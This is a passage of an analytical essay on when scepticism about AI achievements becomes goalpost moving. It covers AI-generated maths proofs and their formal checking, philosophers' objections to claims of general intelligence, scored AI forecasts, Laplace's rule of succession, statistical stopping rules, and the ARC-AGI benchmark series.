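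Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. A badly written proof can still be correct, but experts need longer to check it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result takes about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average. If a machine can produce in hours what people need months to check, it will be reasonable to wait before accepting more and more results.

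### What a computer check leaves open

If Lean code runs without errors, the conclusion follows from the premises. But somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean first, and the software can't check whether the translation states what the mathematicians meant.

Translating theorems into formal statements goes wrong quite often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal and reviewed their own work, but audits by AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. (Seven of the journal's papers had also left out an assumption the theorem needed.) Contributors to a public collection of 3,604 translated statements had made 511 corrections to mistranslations by October 2026.

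The Lean code may also cover less than it seems to. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's October release, initially counted five groups in which the code proved only a companion result or some supporting steps and left out the main claim.

OpenAI's best-known proof had a problem of this kind. In September 2026 it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and published a Lean version with it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes how, a month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that parts of OpenAI's paper didn't match the Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have come up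 with two proofs. The result may well be correct, but people who refused to rely on the paper had a good reason.

Checking can also make a result look better. In December 2026 outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that an OpenAI paper on circuit complexity had solved a harder problem than the one the model was given. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relays the story from New Scientist.

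How long to wait depends on what you want to know. It makes sense to wait until someone has checked a particular theorem before building on it, but a few sound results are enough to show that AI can prove something new. If the 42% figure holds across the 372 groups, about 156 of them have Lean proofs. Even if nine in ten of those were mistranslated, trivial or already known, about 15 would be left. Sutherland's worries are therefore a good reason to doubt any single unchecked manuscript, but they give little reason to doubt that machines can do some original mathematics.

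### Attachment to a published view

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it convinces those opponents. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested something like this in a 2019 paper. They studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published less in those fields, while people who had never worked with them published 8 or 9% more. The newcomers' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

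This is decent evidence that a dominant figure can delay new ideas, even without meaning to, because outsiders hesitate to challenge that person. It is weaker evidence for Planck's claim about opponents. Azoulay and his colleagues counted who published, so their results don't show whether anyone in these fields had changed their mind or refused to.

Hofstadter publicly changed his mind. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about asking GPT-3 deliberately absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered with a date. He took this to show that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

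A year later he said in a podcast interview that it was traumatic to see "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and that this showed he had been naive. (Signals do travel one way while a model produces each word, but that word then becomes input for the next one, which makes a loop of sorts.) He still thought the models of 2023 made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, though he expected that to change very soon.

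Lag explains at most part of the year between the article and the interview, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and he had better evidence by the time he was interviewed. He had also told a group of Google researchers in 2014 that he was terrified by the progress of AI, according to a 2019 book by his former student Melanie Mitchell. A public statement shows only the latest date by which someone had changed their mind.

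He still criticized some of what the models wrote. In July 2023 he complained in The Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him. His conversion is not much of an argument by itself. He said in the interview that the models had a million or even a billion times more knowledge than he did, which nobody has measured. People who have been badly wrong in one direction also sometimes overshoot in the other.

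But he kept to a standard he had named in advance. In 1996 he said it would be terrible if a computer could create music or literature at an artistic level. In 2023 he listed writing poetry among the achievements that had shaken him, and said of the whole development, "I think it's terrifying. I hate it."

### Four questions to ask

When someone discounts a result, it helps to ask:

1. Did they, or anyone else, state the criterion before the result came in?
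2. If they have changed it, what reason do they give, and would that reason have mattered if the machine had failed?
3. What would they accept now?
4. When it comes, do they accept it?

A change of criterion is a correction if the reason for it would have counted whether the machine passed or failed, even if nobody thought of that reason until late. Someone who keeps the old criterion and is waiting for something definite, such as a referee's report or a test of a newer model, is probably just late. Someone who can't name anything they would accept, or who asks for something new each time they get what they asked for, seems to be in denial. We can answer the fourth question only by waiting, but we need the answer because someone can easily say "I'm waiting for confirmation" and never stop waiting.

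The questions work better on arguments than on people, because the same person can make a good objection and a bad one in the same paragraph.

OpenAI's October 2026 announcement about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is a fairly easy case. The company said it had proved that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense, and described this as part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, objects that the official statement of the problem specifically excludes a proof of this type, called weak existence, without further results that OpenAI hasn't established.

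The official statement dates from 2000, specifies what would be needed, and applies to human mathematicians too. If Woit has described the proof correctly, his objection is a correction, and a good one. He also calls the announcement a publicity stunt, but his technical point doesn't depend on whether that is fair. He allows that AI agents may produce a real "blockbuster" result some day, so we may find out how he answers the fourth question.

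### The dispute over human-level intelligence

Vannacci's letter was a reply to a commentary that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published in Nature in February 2026. (Leon Bergen, a linguist, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiment.) The four writers start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, and admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. We infer that other people understand things from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. Chen and his colleagues argue that if we judge machines the same way, current language models qualify as generally intelligent, since they have already done more than we ask of any individual person.

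*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises the article and drew two dozen comments, many of them critical.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the most developed objection. Like Block, he uses a lookup table to argue that intelligence can't consist in giving right answers. How much right answers count as evidence of intelligence depends on what else we know. In a grocery store, you can tell at a glance that something is fruit. If you knew that many people were working hard to make convincing fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. In the same way, he says, we should take into account that these systems were built by engineers and never grew up or went to school.

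Block made this argument in 1981, so it isn't a moved goalpost. The point about fruit is also sound, because the same performance can have a different likelihood ratio in a different kind of system. It was right to re-examine Clever Hans for the same reason. When another commenter asked whether outstanding performance alone could ever convince him, Maudlin replied, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." That is consistent with his view, but while a shopper with doubts can cut the fruit open, Maudlin doesn't say what he would hope to find inside the machine, so his answer to the third question is incomplete.

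Maudlin then goes further and says that language models *prove* that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs needn't be impossibly large. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Unlike his earlier argument, which bears on the evidence, this one would make any evidence support his side, because every new success would count as a further discovery about how much unintelligent systems can do.

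Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that general intelligence may require a system to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and his colleagues grant that current models don't set their own goals, but reply that the Oracle at Delphi, imagined as something that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent. Conner objects, with some justification, that this reply is far too quick for such a disputed question.

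Researchers could test for all three of Conner's requirements, so it is odd that he thinks the requirements would rule out general intelligence in language models even in principle. If the evidence is that today's models don't form their own goals, a later system built on a language model still might. Conner also says clearly that he isn't claiming the models lack general intelligence, only that the article's arguments are hasty, so it would be a mistake to count him as a denier.

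Elisa Freschi, another philosopher, objects that children learn language from very little data while models need an enormous amount. Pinker had said the same about GPT-3 in 2022, and Chollet had made efficient learning part of his definition in 2019, so this standard predates the article. It also gives a clear answer to the third question, which is a model that learns as well as a child from as few words as a child hears. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is a good reply if intelligence means what the models can do now, but it doesn't meet the objection if intelligence means learning quickly, and more test results won't settle which definition people should use.

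Her objection about made-up facts, or "hallucinations", is weaker. She says the models don't really hallucinate but just pick the wrong statistical correlate. Presumably they pick the right one when they answer correctly, so this doesn't distinguish their mistakes from their successes.

A commenter called nikolasdi makes a better version of the objection, arguing that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of her answers are shaky, and we could compare that with her actual mistakes, but with a language model this is "completely unpredictable". In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that when large models answered suitably worded multiple-choice questions, their stated probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training, but noticeably less so after the further training that turned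 it into a chatbot. So "completely" was already wrong, although the complaint may still be fair about the products people use. If nikolasdi hadn't seen these results and would accept them, the objection is ordinary lag. It is the only one of these objections that looks like lag, which suggests that better models alone won't win over most of the critics.

The same questions apply to people who say that machines *have* succeeded. Daniel Story points out that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. When critics mention tasks that need a body, Chen's group calls this an "anthropocentric bias" and says that an alien who could only talk to us by radio would still be intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but it wouldn't meet the group's definition if controlling a body is one of the core cognitive abilities people have.

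They could answer that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows a few exceptions. But they would have to say which exceptions they allow, and how many more would change their minds. Otherwise they can treat each new failure as an exception, just as a sceptic can treat each new success as something that never needed intelligence.

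## Whether the record of fallen limits predicts the next one

Some people skip the disputes about particular results because they think history has already settled the matter. Their argument goes like this:

1. People have often said that machines would never do some task.
2. Machines went on to do it.
3. Today's supposed limits are like the earlier ones.
4. So machines will probably get past today's limits too.

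The first premise is overstated. Hofstadter did speculate that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. But Piet Hut predicted that computers would take a hundred years to beat humans at Go, which was wrong but not a claim that they never would, and Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess described the programs of 1965. A list of refuted limits that includes every outdated "not yet" will be long whatever machines turn out to be able to do.

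The second premise holds for board games, but vaguer tasks are harder to judge. Most people would now say that machines can use words properly, which was on Turing's list of supposed disabilities. Nobody has an agreed way to find out whether one enjoys strawberries and cream. Even fairly definite milestones cause trouble. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* admits that deciding which ones AI had reached was "somewhat subjective". A later change of mind about two of them, one involving StarCraft, moved the experts' error score from 0.19 to 0.21. (A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.)

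The third premise is the weakest. Most of the limits that machines have passed involved tasks with a clear score and plenty of chances to practise, both of which developers need. Running a school well for ten years has neither. Predicting the next limit from the earlier ones therefore risks generalising from an unrepresentative sample of tasks, much as Turing accused his critics of generalising from an unrepresentative sample of machines.

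### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to put a number on arguments of this kind. If something has happened s times in n trials, and you know nothing else about it, the probability that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule comes from treating every long-run rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, then updating on the trials.

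For five named limits that have all fallen, such as chess, Go, poker, the five-minute Turing test and the Winograd puzzles, the rule gives a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the next one will fall. Adding five limits that still stand makes it five falls in ten trials, and the rule then gives 6/12, or 50%. The estimate drops because the list is longer, even though nobody has learned anything new about machines.

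The rule also assumes that each trial provides separate information. If one method accounts for several of the falls, they shouldn't all count as separate trials. With only two independent successes, the rule gives a probability of 3/4 that the next limit will fall.

### Which limits get on the list

People remember the limits that fell because they make good stories. Writers quote Hut's prediction of a hundred years because machines needed only nineteen. If someone correctly predicted in 1997 that machines would still be bad at something today, writers have no particular reason to mention it. A list of five limits that all fell probably comes from someone who started with the machines' successes and then looked for people who had doubted them.

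A more careful search wouldn't fix the other problem, which is that events can refute the claim that machines will never do X but can't confirm it, because a machine might still do X later. Mathematicians can prove a few limits. Turing, for example, showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Without a proof, a "never" claim can only be settled by a machine doing X, which proves the sceptic wrong. Sceptics would therefore have lost every claim settled by events whether machines will eventually do everything or progress is about to stop for good, so we can't use that record to tell which is the case.

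Nobody can refute an optimistic prediction by waiting if it has no date. Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Pierce's question also shows what is wrong with the 50% figure, which treats five standing limits as if they had held for good. Those limits are unresolved. Statisticians call such cases "censored" because the study ends before the event occurs. The usual remedy is to count how long each case has been exposed. As a made-up example, suppose the five fallen limits stood for an average of 30 years each and the five standing ones have lasted ten years each so far. That gives five falls in 200 years, or 2.5% a year. A new limit would then have about a 22% chance of falling within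 ten years and a 63% chance within forty. Leaving out the standing limits would raise these figures to 28% and 74%.

This calculation improves on the 86% figure, which had no date attached. But it assumes a constant yearly rate, which already implies that every limit eventually falls, so it is not evidence that every limit will.

### What the early optimists expected

Optimists who gave dates did badly for a long time. Herbert Simon predicted in a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell the following year, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. He gave the same deadline for a computer to write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value.

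The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he suggested 1978 as the date of the explosion in scientific progress that he thought such a machine would start. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. If the 1978 and 1994 dates refer to roughly the same event, his forecast slipped by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970.

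A sceptic could argue in the same way that because machines have often failed to do what people predicted within ten or twenty years, today's forecasts will fail too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, would support this argument. By early September, it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked one as correct, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. From this record, Laplace's rule gives the next loud prediction a 2/7 chance of coming true, or about 29%.

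But selection bias affects these lists too. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger had interviewed. He suspects the collectors mostly gathered the forecasts that were easy for them to find. One of the most quoted early predictions may not be genuine. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

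Many of his colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. So nearly three-quarters of them expected progress to be slower than in the predictions people now remember from the period.

The two records are consistent, because Simon was wrong about when a computer would become chess champion and Hofstadter was wrong about what kind of program it would be.

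### Forecasts that people have scored

Questions written in advance, with a date, are a better test because they can prove either side wrong. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts from a tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. He found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications. Only 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by then, so this record was partly censored too.

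The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error on benchmarks. In 2022 it asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how well models would do on three tests. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
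|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters' three bad results are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would probably have missed all three.

Forecasters made the same mistake in late 2025 about a set of hard programming-contest problems. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test earlier that year, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating"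 progress.

A reader commented on the post that 33% meant five problems out of 15. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely when you pick the best of several models. But the forecast was about the best score, and a model had already reached 33%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. If this refers to the same 15 problems, the best model solved eight rather than five, and the experts' forecast was even further off.

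Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. He cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, that date was about 28 years too late. Todd also includes his own mistakes, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

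AI progress has been slower than at least one well-known forecast predicted. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace they had forecast. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. For comparison, computer chess advanced at about 25% of the pace Simon had predicted.

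The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model managed 74.5%. The faulty marking that OpenAI's audit later found probably caused part of the shortfall. The scenario's prediction for OpenAI's annual revenue was too low, at $18 billion when the actual figure reached about $20 billion.

### The November 2026 reversal

The "AI 2027" forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo moved his to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. By April he and his colleagues had moved their dates earlier again, and in November they made a much bigger change.

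METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%. They now think that AI will probably reach a point in 2027 where a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI.

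They deserve credit for publishing the 4%, which let everyone see how wrong their model had been. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence that changed their minds. METR says Anthropic redacted most of what it had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. He estimates that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and that at Google the same success rate holds for tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates of these task lengths based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He thinks benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

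Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Even at that speed, the benchmark-based estimates would still be three or four times too long. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that a benchmark score measures how much of the job a machine can do. They don't refute the forecasters who bet on benchmark scores, because those scores did rise.

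### From the next task to all of them

The record does justify distrust when someone says that machines will never do a named task, because knowledgeable people, such as Hofstadter on chess, argued that a machine would need some broader ability to do a task, and then a machine did it without that ability. The count of five out of five doesn't justify this distrust by itself, since the sample isn't fair. The scored forecasts also support it, and nobody chose those questions after seeing the answers. A different kind of sceptical argument, such as a mathematical proof, should be assessed separately.

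It is much harder to get from there to general intelligence. Laplace's rule can also give the probability that the next k limits will all fall. After five falls out of five, it is

6 / (6 + k)

The rule gives a 55% chance that the next five limits will all fall, 38% for the next ten, and about 6% for the next hundred. These figures are probably too low if one new method could do many of the tasks. The rule also excludes from the start the possibility that every limit will fall, because it assigns zero probability to a long-run rate of exactly 1. But the calculation shows how someone can be confident about the next task and still doubt that machines will soon do nearly everything people can.

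Being confident that the next task will fall also limits how much its fall can count as evidence of general intelligence. Suppose you think the task has an 86% chance of falling and the machine has a 1% chance of having general intelligence. By Bayes' rule, the machine's success can raise that 1% to at most 0.01/0.86, or about 1.2%. People who say that a task was always going to fall can't also present its fall as a great surprise that proves machines are intelligent.

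Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks, but that alone is not enough to correct their long-range forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming that it comes before 2100. AI Impacts warns that accuracy on near-term questions may not predict accuracy on long-term ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities to trust.

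Even forecasters who expect rapid automation aren't sure which benchmark results would mean it had arrived. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had been using the length of the coding tasks AI can complete to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They admit that nobody knows how long the tasks would have to be, or whether any length would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

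## Why the cycle has no stopping rule, and what one would look like

Kokotajlo at least published a threshold, so readers could see him lower it. Few people who argue about machine intelligence have one. Statisticians worked out long ago how to set such thresholds before seeing the results.

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a way to inspect a batch of goods without fixing the size of the sample beforehand. An inspector checks one item at a time and keeps a running likelihood ratio for the batch being good rather than bad. Before starting, the inspector draws two lines, at approximately

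upper line = (1 − β) / α

lower line = β / (1 − α)

where α is the tolerable chance of accepting a bad batch and β is the tolerable chance of rejecting a good one. The inspector accepts the batch if the ratio reaches the upper line, rejects it if the ratio reaches the lower line, and otherwise checks another item. If both error rates are 5%, the lines are at 19 and 1/19.

The same method would work for a machine. In the made-up tests from earlier, a pass doubles the ratio and a failure cuts it about 25-fold. Five passes in a row bring the ratio to 32, and testing ends with the verdict "intelligent". A failure on the first test brings it to about 0.04, which is below 1/19, and testing ends with the verdict "not intelligent". Someone who starts out giving the machine a 1% chance of being intelligent would need a ratio of 1,881 to become 95% confident. A machine could meet this higher standard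 by passing eleven tests in a row, if the tests are independent.

The proxy cycle has a lower line and no upper one:

1. Give the machine a test.
2. If it fails, conclude that it isn't intelligent.
3. If it passes, think of another test and go back to step 1.

This procedure can only end at step 2. No run of passes, however long, leads to the verdict "intelligent".

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described something similar in town planning. Their paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) lists ten features of "wicked" problems, such as reducing crime, and one is that they have no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation or a chess problem can tell when they have finished, but planners can always try to understand a social problem better, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

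Rittel and Webber used chess as their example of a problem that does end. Early AI researchers had also turned to chess, replacing the question of whether a machine can think, which has no agreed end, with whether a machine can beat the best human player, which has a clear one. Deep Blue settled the chess question in 1997, but whether a machine can think remained open.

### Nobody passes everything

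A test that stops only when the subject fails will eventually fail almost anyone. Suppose a machine gets each of 500 independent tasks right with probability 0.99. The chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A person with the same error rate would be just as likely to fail. To have an even chance of a perfect score, either could average no more than about one mistake per 720 tasks.

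A critic who keeps looking will find a failure, and we learn very little from it unless we know how long the critic looked. The obvious remedy is to allow some mistakes. If the rule is "no more than ten wrong out of 500", the machine above passes about 99% of the time, while one that gets each task right with probability 0.95 passes less than once in a thousand tries. Somebody has to choose that limit, and the fairest way is probably to give the same 500 tasks to people, one person at a time, and count how many each gets wrong.

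### Chollet's rule and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, has proposed a rule that looks as if it could end the cycle. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post for ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI."

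His own tests try to create such tasks. In ARC-AGI-1, which he wrote in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% four years later. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. It scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing, which cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles.

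Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said that o3 wasn't AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also said early data suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would get over 95% without training.

Chollet was right about the machines. The second version, released in March 2025, used the same kind of grids but harder rules. ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored 0% on it and public reasoning systems scored in single digits. But people found it harder than his remark suggests. eWeek reported that a human panel averaged 60%, and Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* gives 66% for the average person. Chollet was talking about smart people, so this doesn't refute him, but it is odd to call a test easy for regular humans when the average person gets about a third of it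 wrong.

ARC Prize checks whether people can solve each task, not whether any one person can solve them all. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and the designers kept those that at least two people had solved. On the private puzzles in the first version, two testers scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. So a claim that "humans score 100%" describes a group's combined results, while the machine's score comes from one model. This is the 500-task problem again, except that one person's success can make up for another's failure.

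The third version is a set of small games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that they come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so a player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and use what it has learned in harder levels. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), stresses that the player gets no help in working out the win conditions.

The scoring is strict. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it at the launch, the score for each completed level is

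(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A machine that finished every level but took ten times as many actions would score 1%, so the tiny launch scores don't show that machines finished hardly any levels. Most of the ten people would have scored below 100% too.

The table shows how far the best scores have moved. The right-hand column comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page as of 22 November 2026.

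| Version | What the solver has to do | Early scores | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infer harder rules of the same kind | Single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn games without instructions | 0.50% | 100.00% |

The best score on the games was 0.37% in the original report and 0.50% in an April revision. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores below 0.5% for both models. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later.

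### What happened when a machine passed

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. At one of the lower effort settings, switching to this harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

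There is a case for each figure. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. But the people who took the test didn't have their memories wiped between moves, so the higher figure may be the fairer comparison with them.

Chollet had addressed this kind of case shortly before the 99.9% result, when OpenAI disputed an earlier model's score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or contained knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for the test. By that standard, the 99.9% looks legitimate.

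OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had reached the test's ceiling. ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes the foundation's other founder, Mike Knoop, as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize had said at the launch that a full score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard after the result. The reason it gave in September was that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals while the world doesn't, which would have been just as true if Astra had failed. It also conceded that its researchers had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even when they won. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels.

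Still, a test that couldn't have led to the verdict "AGI" is an instance of the three-step procedure above. At launch, the test was presented as more than that, at least in other people's reports. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* suggested that the games could serve as an early warning. The best score then rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months, and the foundation began thinking about the next test.

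By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100.00%. (The results page doesn't name the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these are presumably not standard-harness scores.) Some other recent models still score very low on the third version. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, got 81.7% on the second version but 2.55% on the third. That suggests the games measure something the grids don't, and it supports the view in *Summits and Goalposts* that Chollet and his colleagues could release a fourth version without moving the goalposts. But a series of tests can meet Lakatos's standard for good science and still never end.

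### Can Chollet's rule ever take effect?

TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop, reports that work on a fourth version had begun by March and that a fifth was planned. It also restates Chollet's rule, saying that the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test.

After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems. Ordinary people don't find that easy, and most don't produce important innovations either. If the designers need tasks like these because they can no longer think of simple ones, then by Chollet's own rule the verdict should be close to "yes". They may still find simple versions, since children invent new games without any training. It will be worth checking how an average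 person does on the fourth version before drawing conclusions from the machines' scores.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe that a task is impossible to devise. People can only try and fail, and the rule doesn't say how long they have to try. The low opening scores don't help, because the designers pick tasks that current models do badly on. The technical report calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". A score near zero on a new version shows that the designers found a gap, but not how much of human ability models still lack.

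The rule would work better with a limit on the search. Suppose a foundation offered a large prize to any team that could find, within a year, 100 tasks that four out of five ordinary adults could do on their own and the best public model mostly couldn't. If no team succeeded, the verdict would be that AI matches ordinary people on tasks of that kind. The numbers are arbitrary, but everyone would know in advance when the argument would end.

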